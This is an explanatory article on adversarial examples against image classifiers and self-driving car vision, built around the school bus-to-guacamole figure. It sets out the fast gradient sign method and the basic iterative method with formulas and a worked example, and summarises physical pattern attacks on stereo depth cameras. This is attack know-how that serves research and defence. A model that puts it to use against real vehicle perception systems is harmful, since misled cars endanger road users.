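# Adversarial Examples and Autonomous Vehicle Vision: The Basic Iterative Method and Imperceptible Perturbations

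## The school bus picture and the argument drawn from it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong, even though the model handled the original correctly. The input can be a sound, a text or a radar reading, but most research has studied neural networks that classify photographs. Self-driving cars use related networks to interpret camera images, so the findings about photographs raised questions about road safety.

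In February 2021 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues. One of its figures has three panels. The left panel shows a photograph of a school bus, captioned "School bus (1.00)". The middle panel shows the perturbation, the change that the attack adds to the photograph, amplified ten times. The right panel, captioned "Guacamole (0.98)", shows the altered photograph, which a person would still take for a school bus.

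Inception v3, an image classifier, produced the captions under the two photographs. The perturbation comes from the basic iterative method, which builds up a change in small steps. Dede and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbation, the number of steps, or whether guacamole was the attack's intended label or just the one that resulted, so nobody could recreate the image from the caption alone.

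### What the network takes in and gives out

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced Inception v3 in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which lists the network's fixed input size as 299 by 299 by 3, or 268,203 pixel values. The attack adds a perturbation to these values, which is a list of the same length with positive and negative entries. If no entry is larger than 4 in either direction, a pixel value of 120 ends up between 116 and 124.

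The network has 42 layers and just under 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Most of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a dark area. Training on labelled photographs produces the filters, so nobody writes them by hand.

Those photographs come from ImageNet, a very large collection that researchers assembled for object recognition research. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest built on it. The organisers gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled them by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The categories include both school buses and guacamole because people photograph both. No category contains another, and each photograph has exactly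 one correct label, even if it shows other things too. The stated purpose was to help retrieve and annotate photographs, and driving was not part of it.

The bus picture comes from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy. Inception v3's top label is wrong for 21.2 per cent of such photographs when it gets a single view of each, so a wrong label from this network is not unusual. The error on the bus needs explaining because the network labelled it correctly, with the highest score the caption can show, until someone changed the picture slightly.

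The scores in brackets come from the last layer. It produces one raw number per category, called a logit, and a function named softmax turns the 1,000 logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into positive scores that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The network has no output for "none of these", and its scores for the 1,000 categories must add up to 1. For guacamole to score 0.98, its exponentiated logit must be 49 times the sum of the other 999. If nearly all of that sum comes from one category, guacamole's logit needs to be only 3.9 higher than that category's, because exponentials grow fast.

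A score of 0.98 means a 98 per cent chance that the label is right only if the network is calibrated, which means that its scores match its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions that each score 0.8, 80 should be correct. They compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The smaller network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The deeper one was more accurate, but its scores were well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most later models are only slightly overconfident on images like those they were trained on, though they tend to become more so as the images grow less familiar.

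Better calibration would not make the reading correct. Calibration is an average over photographs from the usual source, whereas an attack produced the guacamole image by searching for changes that would mislead this network. The score still matters in practice, as Guo and colleagues explain with the example of a self-driving car. If the car's network cannot confidently predict whether an obstacle is ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. A wrong answer with a score of 0.98 would not trigger that fallback.

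### The loss and the input gradient

Training needs one number for how badly the network did on a photograph. For classifiers that number is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the score that the true category received:

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X)

Here X is the image and y is its true category. A score of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the score approaches 0. We can bound the loss using the captions of the school bus figure. On the original photograph, the score for "school bus" rounds to 1.00, so it is at least 0.995 and the loss is at most 0.005. On the altered photograph, the score for "guacamole" is at least 0.975, so the score for "school bus" is at most 0.025 and the loss is at least 3.7. The perturbation therefore multiplied the loss by over 700.

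Training, by contrast, keeps raising the true category's score even after the model labels the image correctly, because a higher score always lowers the loss a little further. Szegedy and colleagues warned that this can make a model "too confident", and they softened the training labels of Inception v3 to limit the effect.

Training software lowers the loss by using a gradient, which is a list of slopes. It keeps the photograph fixed, calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed, and then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how fast the loss changes with each of the photograph's 268,203 pixel values. This second list, called the input gradient, shows which pixel values to raise and which to lower in order to increase the loss. Back-propagation computes both lists, so anyone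 equipped to train a network can also attack it. The attack takes little computation. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which introduced the basic iterative method, says the simplest gradient attack needs one run of back-propagation.

Computing the input gradient directly does require the parameters, and this divides attacks by what the attacker knows:

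- A white-box attack is one that the attacker makes with full knowledge of the model. The school bus picture is an example, since the basic iterative method works from the input gradient.
- A black-box attack is one that the attacker makes without access to the model's internals, at most by submitting inputs and reading the answers.
- Transfer is the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one its maker worked with. It gives a black-box attacker a way in: build the example on a substitute network, then try it on the real target.

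NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that white-box attacks are studied mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries, and it describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind. The distinction matters for cars because Inception v3 is available to any researcher, whereas carmakers disclose little about their networks. An outsider would have to steal or reverse-engineer a carmaker's network, query it, or hope that an attack developed on another network also works on it.

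### From the camera to the brakes

Dede and colleagues describe the usual design of an autonomous vehicle as a pipeline from perception through planning to control. Suppose that a real school bus is ahead of the car. In each camera frame, a network called an object detector draws a box around the bus and labels it with a category. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, estimates the bus's heading and speed, and predicts where it will go next. Many vehicles combine the camera data with readings from radar or from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The planner uses this information to choose a behaviour, such as waiting behind the bus, and a path that carries it out. The controller turns the path into commands for the steering, the accelerator and the brakes.

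Inception v3 is a 2015 image classifier that scores a whole picture. It doesn't output position or speed or use information from the previous frame, so it has no place in this chain. The gap between classifying an image and what a car needs is larger for some objects than for others. To avoid hitting a bus, a car needs to know where the bus is and how it is moving, and it could brake correctly for a large obstacle even if it labeled it wrongly. For a traffic sign, the label is nearly all the car needs. Dede and colleagues used traffic signs in their own experiment, and a misread speed limit is easier to connect to bad driving than a bus misclassified as guacamole.

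Still, the classifier is related to the networks in the car, because engineers commonly build object detectors on top of classification architectures. Szegedy and colleagues observed that improvements in classification tend to carry over to other vision tasks. Weaknesses might carry over as well. Dede and colleagues cite this relationship to justify their focus on classifiers, describing autonomous vehicles as "composed of multiple classification systems working on images".

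Dede and colleagues drew their 2021 account of the pipeline mainly from published research and cautioned that it may not match what manufacturers install. They noted a trend towards end-to-end systems, in which one network covers several stages or even converts camera images directly into steering commands. Tesla and Motional have since adopted this approach. Such a car may have no explicit label between the camera and the wheel for an attacker to change, but it still has a network with an input gradient.

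### The argument in five premises

Dede and colleagues call adversarial machine learning "an immediate threat for AVs", AVs being autonomous vehicles, and the school bus is their illustration of how an attack on computer vision works. They also write that the evidence to date consists of theoretical analysis and of experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. They do not set their reasoning out in numbered steps, but to get from the picture to a threat on the road one has to accept something like this:

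1. Changes too small for people to notice make image classifiers fail.
2. An attacker can get such a change to the network inside a vehicle.
3. The networks in vehicles share the weakness of the classifiers.
4. The resulting error alters how the vehicle drives.
5. Defences do not prevent it.

The following sections test these premises in turn. The picture is evidence for the first premise and little else, and it shows only one photograph and one network. Measurements are needed to establish how general the effect is, and what "too small to notice" means when the figure has to magnify the change tenfold to display it.

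The attack in the school bus picture requires writing pixel values directly into the network's input. In a vehicle, the attacker would have to break into the onboard computer to do this, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The alternative is to alter something in the street so that the camera records the change. But the school bus perturbation is a list of 268,203 numbers fitted to one photograph. If the bus moves forward a metre or the sun goes behind a cloud, the camera records different pixel values, and the list no longer corresponds to them.

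Whether vehicle networks share the weakness has to be tested, which is hard for outsiders to do while manufacturers keep their systems private. Whether an error changes how the car drives depends on everything downstream of the detector. A tracker that has followed a bus for two seconds need not drop it because of one bad frame, and lidar will keep detecting a large solid object even if the camera network misclassifies it. An attack may have to succeed in many consecutive frames before the car behaves differently. The premise about defences can be read strongly or weakly. Dede and colleagues find limits in every defence they review, but a defence that stops most attacks would still reduce the threat.

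All five premises also have to be true of the same attack. A pattern faint enough to escape notice may be too faint to work once a camera captures it, while a bold sticker that still works is visible to passers-by. An attack that uses full knowledge of a network may succeed nearly always, but one that an outsider could carry out with a printer may succeed only occasionally. Sound experiments on different kinds of attack could therefore support every premise even if no single attack can turn an unnoticed change into a dangerous manoeuvre.

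## What counts as an adversarial example, and when a change is imperceptible

The argument's first premise is that changes too small for people to notice make image classifiers fail. Testing this premise requires a definition of "adversarial example" and a measure of "small", and researchers disagree about both.

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They described their changes to the images as "imperceptibly small", and their usage contains three conditions:

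- The model classified the original correctly.
- The change is small.
- Somebody chose the change because it causes the error.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept all of this and wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted a looser definition that Goodfellow had published with other colleagues in 2017. It covers any input that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and requires neither an original photograph nor a limit on the change. Both definitions are still in use.

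In the narrower definition, keeping the change small serves two purposes. The first is to keep the true label fixed. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an altered photograph no longer records a real scene, so it is hard to say what its correct label is. They assume that a small change leaves the original label correct, and they count any other answer as an error. The second purpose is stealth, since people who could stop the attack may not notice a small change. A change can keep the label fixed without being stealthy. For example, painting a moustache on the front of a school bus doesn't change its true label, but everyone can see the moustache.

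### The conditions applied to hard cases

The standard example is a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich, which Elsayed and colleagues mention in the first sentence of their paper. Szegedy and colleagues produced their "ostrich" images in 2013 with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They chose the wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. They could not solve this problem exactly for such a network, so they minimised the sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label "ostrich", adjusting the relative weight of the two terms until the label changed.

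Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this was calculated as it was for handwritten digits, as the square root of the mean squared change, it equals about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. The ostrich example meets all three conditions: the network classified the original correctly, the change was tiny, and a search selected the change for its effect.

Random noise of the same size meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it can be used to test whether the choice of change matters. Szegedy and colleagues ran this test with three small networks, each trained on 30,000 handwritten digits. They made adversarial versions of new digits against each network. With an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, again on a scale from 0 to 1, each network misclassified every digit made against it. With random noise of about that strength, the networks misclassified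 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of digits, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 per cent of clean digits. Even with noise at a strength of 1, when people can hardly read the digits, the networks classified about half of them correctly.

Noise can become adversarial, though, if an attacker keeps drawing random changes and stops at the first one that works. Gilmer and colleagues did something similar. They drew a line at a random angle across a digit and tested the result on a network that other researchers had trained to resist small perturbations. They needed a median of six tries to find an error. Because they selected among the random lines, the attack meets the condition of choice, but it doesn't meet the condition of smallness because the line is plainly visible.

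Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images with an evolutionary algorithm instead of altering photographs. The algorithm mutates an image at random and keeps the result if its AlexNet score for any of the 1,000 categories beats the previous best for that category. In one version, a small function set each pixel's colour from its position, which favoured repetition and symmetry. After 5,000 generations the median score across the categories was 88 per cent, about what natural photographs get, and many images scored 99.99 per cent or more. The best known is a pattern of yellow and black stripes that the network labelled "school bus".

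The stripes fail two conditions. There was no original for the network to classify correctly, and without one nobody can judge the size of the change. The condition of choice holds only in part, because the algorithm selected images for high scores but Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the results would be recognisable. The right answer is also unclear, since a person would reject all 1,000 categories and the network cannot. Nguyen and colleagues called their products "fooling images". The separate name is worth keeping because giving a confident label to a meaningless pattern is a different fault from failing to recognise a real bus.

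In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception v3, the network in the guacamole picture, by changing only an object's position and orientation. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, including a school bus, against a plain background. On ordinary views, the network labelled 83 per cent of the images correctly. When positions and orientations were drawn at random, the median share of correct labels across the 30 objects fell to 3 per cent. The network recognised the front view of the school bus extremely well but failed when the bus was upside down or too close. It also failed on real photographs of objects in odd poses.

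That 3 per cent is not an estimate of the error rate on the road, because the random draw made every orientation equally likely and buses are rarely upside down. In a second, more worrying experiment, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had classified correctly, changed one parameter at a time, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards and 10 degrees for turning it to the side. A shift of two pixels across the image could also cause an error.

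Which conditions these images meet depends on how they were produced. If the same bus in an ordinary pose counts as the original, the network classified the original correctly. The change is small for a turn of 8 degrees but not for an overturned bus. Nobody chose the poses in the random draw or in the photographs from the internet. In a further experiment, however, Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, and their best method succeeded in a median of 92 per cent of trials. So of two identical pictures of an overturned bus, one could be an accident and the other an attack. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the case on the boundary between adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation, which is a model's ability to handle inputs unlike its training data. The car in front of the bus has the same problem either way, but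 the frequency differs because accidents rarely produce such scenes, while an attacker can arrange one at a chosen place and time.

The last case involves distance instead of labels. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. For each point x in the left picture, software tries a range of sideways offsets d and calculates how badly the right picture matches at each of them. It keeps the offset with the lowest mismatch C(x, d) and converts it to a distance, with a large offset meaning a near object. Suppose that the object carries a pattern that repeats every s pixels. Then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out,

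C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

Several offsets now fit about equally well, and if the software picks the wrong one, it puts the object at the wrong distance.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) exploits this ambiguity with an attack that uses simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. The attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial camera. In a real driving test, half a second of exposure triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says "these things can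 also happen naturally", for instance with the regular bars of a fence.

Repetition does not always have this effect. In one *DepthVanish* test, a patch with a plainly repeated pattern was 7 metres away and was estimated to be 7.1 metres away, so *DepthVanish* optimises the structure of the patch instead. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness they found to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their two views. The spacing of the pattern and the make of the camera probably both matter.

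The striped car meets two of the three conditions. It has a correct original, because the camera can measure the distance to a plain car, and the attackers chose the pattern for its effect, whereas nobody chose the fence for that reason. It fails the third condition, smallness, because anyone can see the stripes. Two of the systems that Bhupathiraju and colleagues misled are also conventional matching algorithms with no learned model. Gilmer and colleagues would not object to that, because they hold that hand-written programs and people can fall for adversarial inputs too. For road safety, it matters more that people can see the pattern and have no reason to suspect it.

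### Three measures of the size of a change

To put a number on "small", researchers usually take a norm, which measures the length of a list of numbers. Here the list is the perturbation δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, and for Inception v3 it has n = 268,203 entries. Three measures are common:

- The max norm is the largest change to any one pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points in a space with n dimensions: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
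- The count of changed values, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of entries that are not zero. Mathematicians do not regard it as a true norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.

The basic iterative method uses the max norm, so no pixel value may change by more than a perturbation budget, ε, which the user sets. The search that produced the ostrich example minimised the Euclidean norm. Counting the changed pixels suits an attacker who can alter only part of a scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign.

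The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank the same changes differently. Suppose one change alters every pixel value by 8, while another adds a sticker that alters 2 per cent of the values by 200 and covers a square of about 42 by 42 pixels. The Euclidean norm is 8 × √268,203, or about 4,143, for the first change and 200 × √5,364, or about 14,650, for the sticker. The third row in the table below adds a much smaller sticker, about 9 pixels across.

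| Change | Max norm | Euclidean norm | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on every value | 8 | 4,143 | 268,203 |
| 200 on 2% of values | 200 | 14,650 | 5,364 |
| 200 on 0.1% of values | 200 | 3,274 | 268 |

The overall change is smaller than the large sticker by the max norm and the Euclidean norm, but fifty times larger by the number of changed pixels. Compared with the small sticker, it is larger by the Euclidean norm as well as by the number of changed pixels. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the measure, and a network that withstands every change within a budget set by one measure may still fail on a change that is small by another.

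None of the three norms measures what people see. Adding 8 to every value brightens the photograph slightly, and few viewers would notice without the original beside it. Adding 8 to some values and subtracting 8 from the others gives the same three norms, but the result could be a fine grain that disappears among leaves or faint lettering that stands out against a clear sky. The norms don't depend on where the changes fall or what pattern they form.

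These distance measures can also give large values for changes that people can't see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, but wherever a yellow panel meets a black stripe, the shift replaces bright values with dark ones, and a single pixel value may change by 200. Raising the budget does not solve the problem, because it would allow obviously damaged pictures long before it allowed the shifted one. Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a demonstration by Wang and Bovik in which several versions of a photograph are at the same Euclidean distance from the original, yet some look far more altered than others.

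A change with a small enough norm is invisible whatever its shape. Elsayed and colleagues mention the extreme case, a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon. The perturbation is smaller than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. With larger budgets, it is harder to judge whether a change is visible. The school bus figure magnifies the change tenfold, which suggests that its makers thought the change hard to see at its true strength, but only tests with viewers can establish whether people notice a change or respond to it.

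### Experiments with human viewers

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that mislead networks also mislead people. For each picture, 38 people chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture stayed on the screen for about 63 milliseconds, and a rapid series of high-contrast patterns followed to cut short further visual processing. The researchers wanted people to make some mistakes even on clean pictures so that small effects would show up in the error rate.

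They made the perturbations against ten networks at once, including Inception v3. They added a layer that blurs the picture away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does, to bring the networks closer to human vision. The perturbation budget was ε = 32, about an eighth of the full range of pixel values. They deliberately made it large enough for people to notice on the screen, though a viewer with enough time would still name the animal or vegetable correctly.

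The control condition used the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps all three norms the same but breaks the match between the perturbation and the picture. On two networks that had not been used to make the images, the unflipped perturbations succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of the answers.

People showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped controls. The corresponding counts were 19 and 16 out of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 and 23 out of 32 for vegetables.

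A further condition, with a slightly larger budget of 40, gave viewers a choice between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". In all three groups, people picked the attack's class more often than chance would predict, so the perturbation carried some information about the class and probably did more than spoil the picture. But a visible change to a picture shown for a sixteenth of a second is very different from an unnoticed change to a road sign.

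Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, extended this question to smaller changes. In their first experiment, which had the same design and numbers of participants as the earlier study, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for the flipped control. They were wary of this result because, in a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5 per cent of the adversarial pictures and 8.9 per cent of the controls. Perturbations of that size may therefore simply hide useful details.

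Three further experiments avoided both the short exposure and the large budget. Each had nearly 400 participants and used budgets from 2 to 16. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like some class, such as a cat. The pairs differed between experiments:

- In Experiment 2 the photograph did show the class in question. One version made networks more confident of it and the other made them less confident.
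- In Experiment 3 the photograph showed something else. One version pushed networks towards the class, and the other carried the same perturbation as a mirror image.
- In Experiment 4 the two versions pushed networks towards two different wrong classes, such as elephant and clock.

In all three experiments, people tended to choose the version that the networks also favoured. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 in the other two, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The bias grew with ε.

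The task can reveal such a small effect because both pictures show the same thing, so people have to choose based on whatever differences remain. Someone who says that one of two pictures of a vase looks slightly more like a cat still sees two vases, whereas a network given the same perturbation may no longer classify the picture as a vase. The experiments are therefore consistent with the claim that people still recognize the altered picture correctly, but they weaken the stronger claim that such perturbations are meaningless noise to the human eye.

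Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested a different ability, that of anticipating the label a machine had given to a strange image. They used five kinds of images: collages of features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, natural photographs and 3D objects. People reliably agreed with the machine on all five. According to the 2018 preprint, they also got better with practice, as accuracy was higher on the last trial than on the first.

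Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the significance of this agreement. They found that it was weak and varied widely between people and between images, and they attributed what remained to educated guesses. For example, someone shown yellow and black stripes and asked to choose between "school bus" and "penguin" can answer from colour alone. In five experiments, they varied the images, the answer options, the attack and the network's training data. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

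Their criticism applies to claims that people and networks see alike, and the first premise doesn't depend on such a claim. It is more relevant to that premise that Zhou and Firestone could not tell, before collecting the data, which images people would be able to decipher. They suggest that human testing may always be necessary to find the images that people truly cannot read. This fits the problem with the norms, since no formula can yet substitute for human viewers. All of these studies showed pictures on a screen to people who were paying attention to them, and none measured whether a driver or pedestrian would notice something wrong with an object in the street.

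### Whether an attacker has to go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues questioned why anyone concerned with security should care about unnoticeable changes in the first place. They sorted attacks by the freedom that the attacker has and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

- An indistinguishable perturbation starts from an input that the attacker cannot choose, and nobody may be able to tell the result from the original.
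- A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious as long as the content survives. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop or re-film it to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers don't mind.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks or sounds real to the people present, such as a disguise that gets past both a face recognition camera and the guards.
- A content-constrained input has to deliver something, as a spam email has to deliver its advertisement.
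- An unconstrained input can be anything at all. A thief who holds a mask up to a stolen phone to unlock it has nobody to deceive except the phone.

They found examples for every kind except the first, a change that people cannot distinguish from the original. In July 2018 they knew of no real product or service where an attacker would need one. An attacker might prefer such a change, but if it failed, a more visible one would usually be enough.

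They mainly criticised the field's most popular example, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Such an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both are easier than computing a perturbation, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Designers therefore have to make a self-driving car safe at junctions where it detects no stop sign, even if nobody ever attacks it.

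They added what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary input wrong. Inception v3 mislabels about one in five ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who only wants a wrong label and can keep submitting photographs will soon get one.

One reply is that small perturbations test the model, whether or not real attackers use them. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, made a similar point in one of its footnotes. He wrote that research on small perturbations is useful basic research if it illuminates the shortcomings of deep networks, and that it may bear on security later. His co-authors held that a model that makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the share hardly matters to an attacker compared with whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably, and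 are common to many models. On an undefended network, gradient attacks nearly always find errors, even though these errors make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images. A later section explains why.

Small budgets also have a practical advantage unrelated to stealth. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, so a program can generate and label thousands of test images without asking anyone what each one shows. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but criticize what researchers then did with the results. Early researchers treated small norms as a toy problem and hoped that their solutions would carry over to other kinds of change. By 2018 the best solutions were models that researchers had trained on the norm itself, and these did not seem to withstand other changes. Success against small perturbations is therefore poor evidence of security. A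 failure is still informative, because a model that fails to recognize a school bus after a change of a few steps per pixel value has a flaw, even if no criminal would exploit it that way.

The other reply is that stealth is useful wherever people inspect the scene or the data. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and may be easier to deny. Writing about security cameras in 2014, Nguyen and colleagues noted that people nearby might not realise anything was wrong if an attacker could pass a face check with a pattern that looks like noise.

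A stealthy attack can also fail if someone checks the machine's output against the image. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. A clerk who reviews the photographs will still read the plate correctly, because the change is too slight to mislead a person. A car that brakes or drives on within a second leaves no time for such a check, so the relevant inspectors are people who might notice the altered object beforehand and remove it.

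How much stealth an attack needs depends on how long it has to last. An attacker who wants one car to miss one stop sign can take the sign down a minute before the car arrives. But if the sign has to mislead driverless cars for weeks, it must look ordinary enough that every passing driver and road worker leaves it alone. They have no original to compare it with, so this requirement is much looser than a max norm of 8, and a scuffed or striped surface might meet it.

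## How the basic iterative method builds the perturbation

The basic iterative method repeats a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 and demonstrated it by altering an image of a panda so that a network labeled it a gibbon. Both attacks are designed to raise the loss as far as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

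### One large step

An exact solution is out of reach for a network like Inception v3, because its loss is too complicated a function of the pixel values. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, which is accurate close to the original photograph. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the entries of the input gradient at the original image X. For a small perturbation δ,

J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

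Each pixel value now has its own term, and no term depends on the others, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice within the budget is δᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either choice adds ε|gᵢ| to the approximate loss. The complete attack is therefore

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

where ∇J is the input gradient, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or, if the slope is exactly zero, 0.

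Taking the sign of the gradient discards the steepness of each slope, so a pixel value with a slope of 0.001 moves just as far as one with a slope of 3. The max norm counts only the largest change, so moving the other values less would not reduce it. With a limit on the Euclidean norm, every change counts toward the limit, and the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) present this version as a separate attack, the fast gradient method, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*.

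FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. The slopes therefore keep their signs however much the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits wrong and 99 per cent of the FGSM versions. Their budget was a quarter of the full range, or about 64 on the scale from 0 to 255. That is far too much for a photograph, but people could still read the digits, which are almost purely black and white.

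In a deep network, the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel may shrink or reverse before the pixel has moved by ε, and FGSM does not recompute it along the way. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an ImageNet network's error rate on FGSM images stayed between 63 and 69 per cent for ε from 2 to 32, so making ε sixteen times larger hardly helped the attack.

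### Many small steps

The basic iterative method, from the same researchers' *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, moves a short way, recomputes the gradient and moves again:

1. Start with a copy of the original image.
2. Use back-propagation to find the input gradient at the current image, with the true label in the loss, and keep only the signs.
3. Add a small step α to every pixel value with a positive slope, and subtract α from every one with a negative slope.
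4. Clip the result. A value more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and a value below 0 or above 255 goes back into that range.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

As a formula,

X₀ = X

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₖ + α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, y)) }

For a single pixel value that was x in the original and is x′ after a step, Kurakin and colleagues define the clip as

Clip{x′} = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

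The inner part of the clipping function raises a pixel value that has fallen too low, and the outer part lowers one that has risen too high. With ε = 4, a value that started at 120 and has reached 125 is lowered to 124. A value that started at 253 can rise only to 255, the top of the pixel scale, even though ε alone would allow 257.

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. They took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4, 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This is a few more than the ε steps a pixel value needs to reach the edge of its budget when α = 1. They chose the number by rule of thumb, to let the image reach the edge while keeping the computation manageable. Dong and colleagues instead divide the budget by the number of steps, so that α = ε/T for T steps. The image then cannot exceed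 the budget, but a pixel value reaches the edge only if its slope has the same sign at every step.

### A worked example with two pixel values

A made-up loss with only two pixel values shows what the extra steps achieve. Let u and v be the changes to the two values, and let the loss be

J = 10 − (u − 2)² + v

The budget is ε = 4, and both original values are far enough from 0 and 255 that the limits of the scale don't matter. At the start u = v = 0, so the loss is 10 − 4 + 0 = 6. The slope for u is −2(u − 2), which is 4 at the start, and the slope for v is always 1.

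Both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget, to (4, 4). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 6 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 26 there, but the actual loss is 10 − 4 + 4 = 10. All of the gain comes from v. The loss peaks at u = 2, and FGSM moved u so far past the peak that u contributes the same amount to the loss as it did at the start.

The basic iterative method with α = 1 takes five steps for this budget. Each row of the table gives the slopes at the start of a step and, in the last three columns, the position and the loss at the end.

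| Step | Slope for u | Slope for v | u | v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

After one step, the loss is already as high as FGSM's. After two steps, the slope for u is zero, so u stops changing. The slope for v never reaches zero, so v keeps rising until the fifth step takes it to 5 and clipping returns it to 4. The final loss of 14 is the highest possible within the budget.

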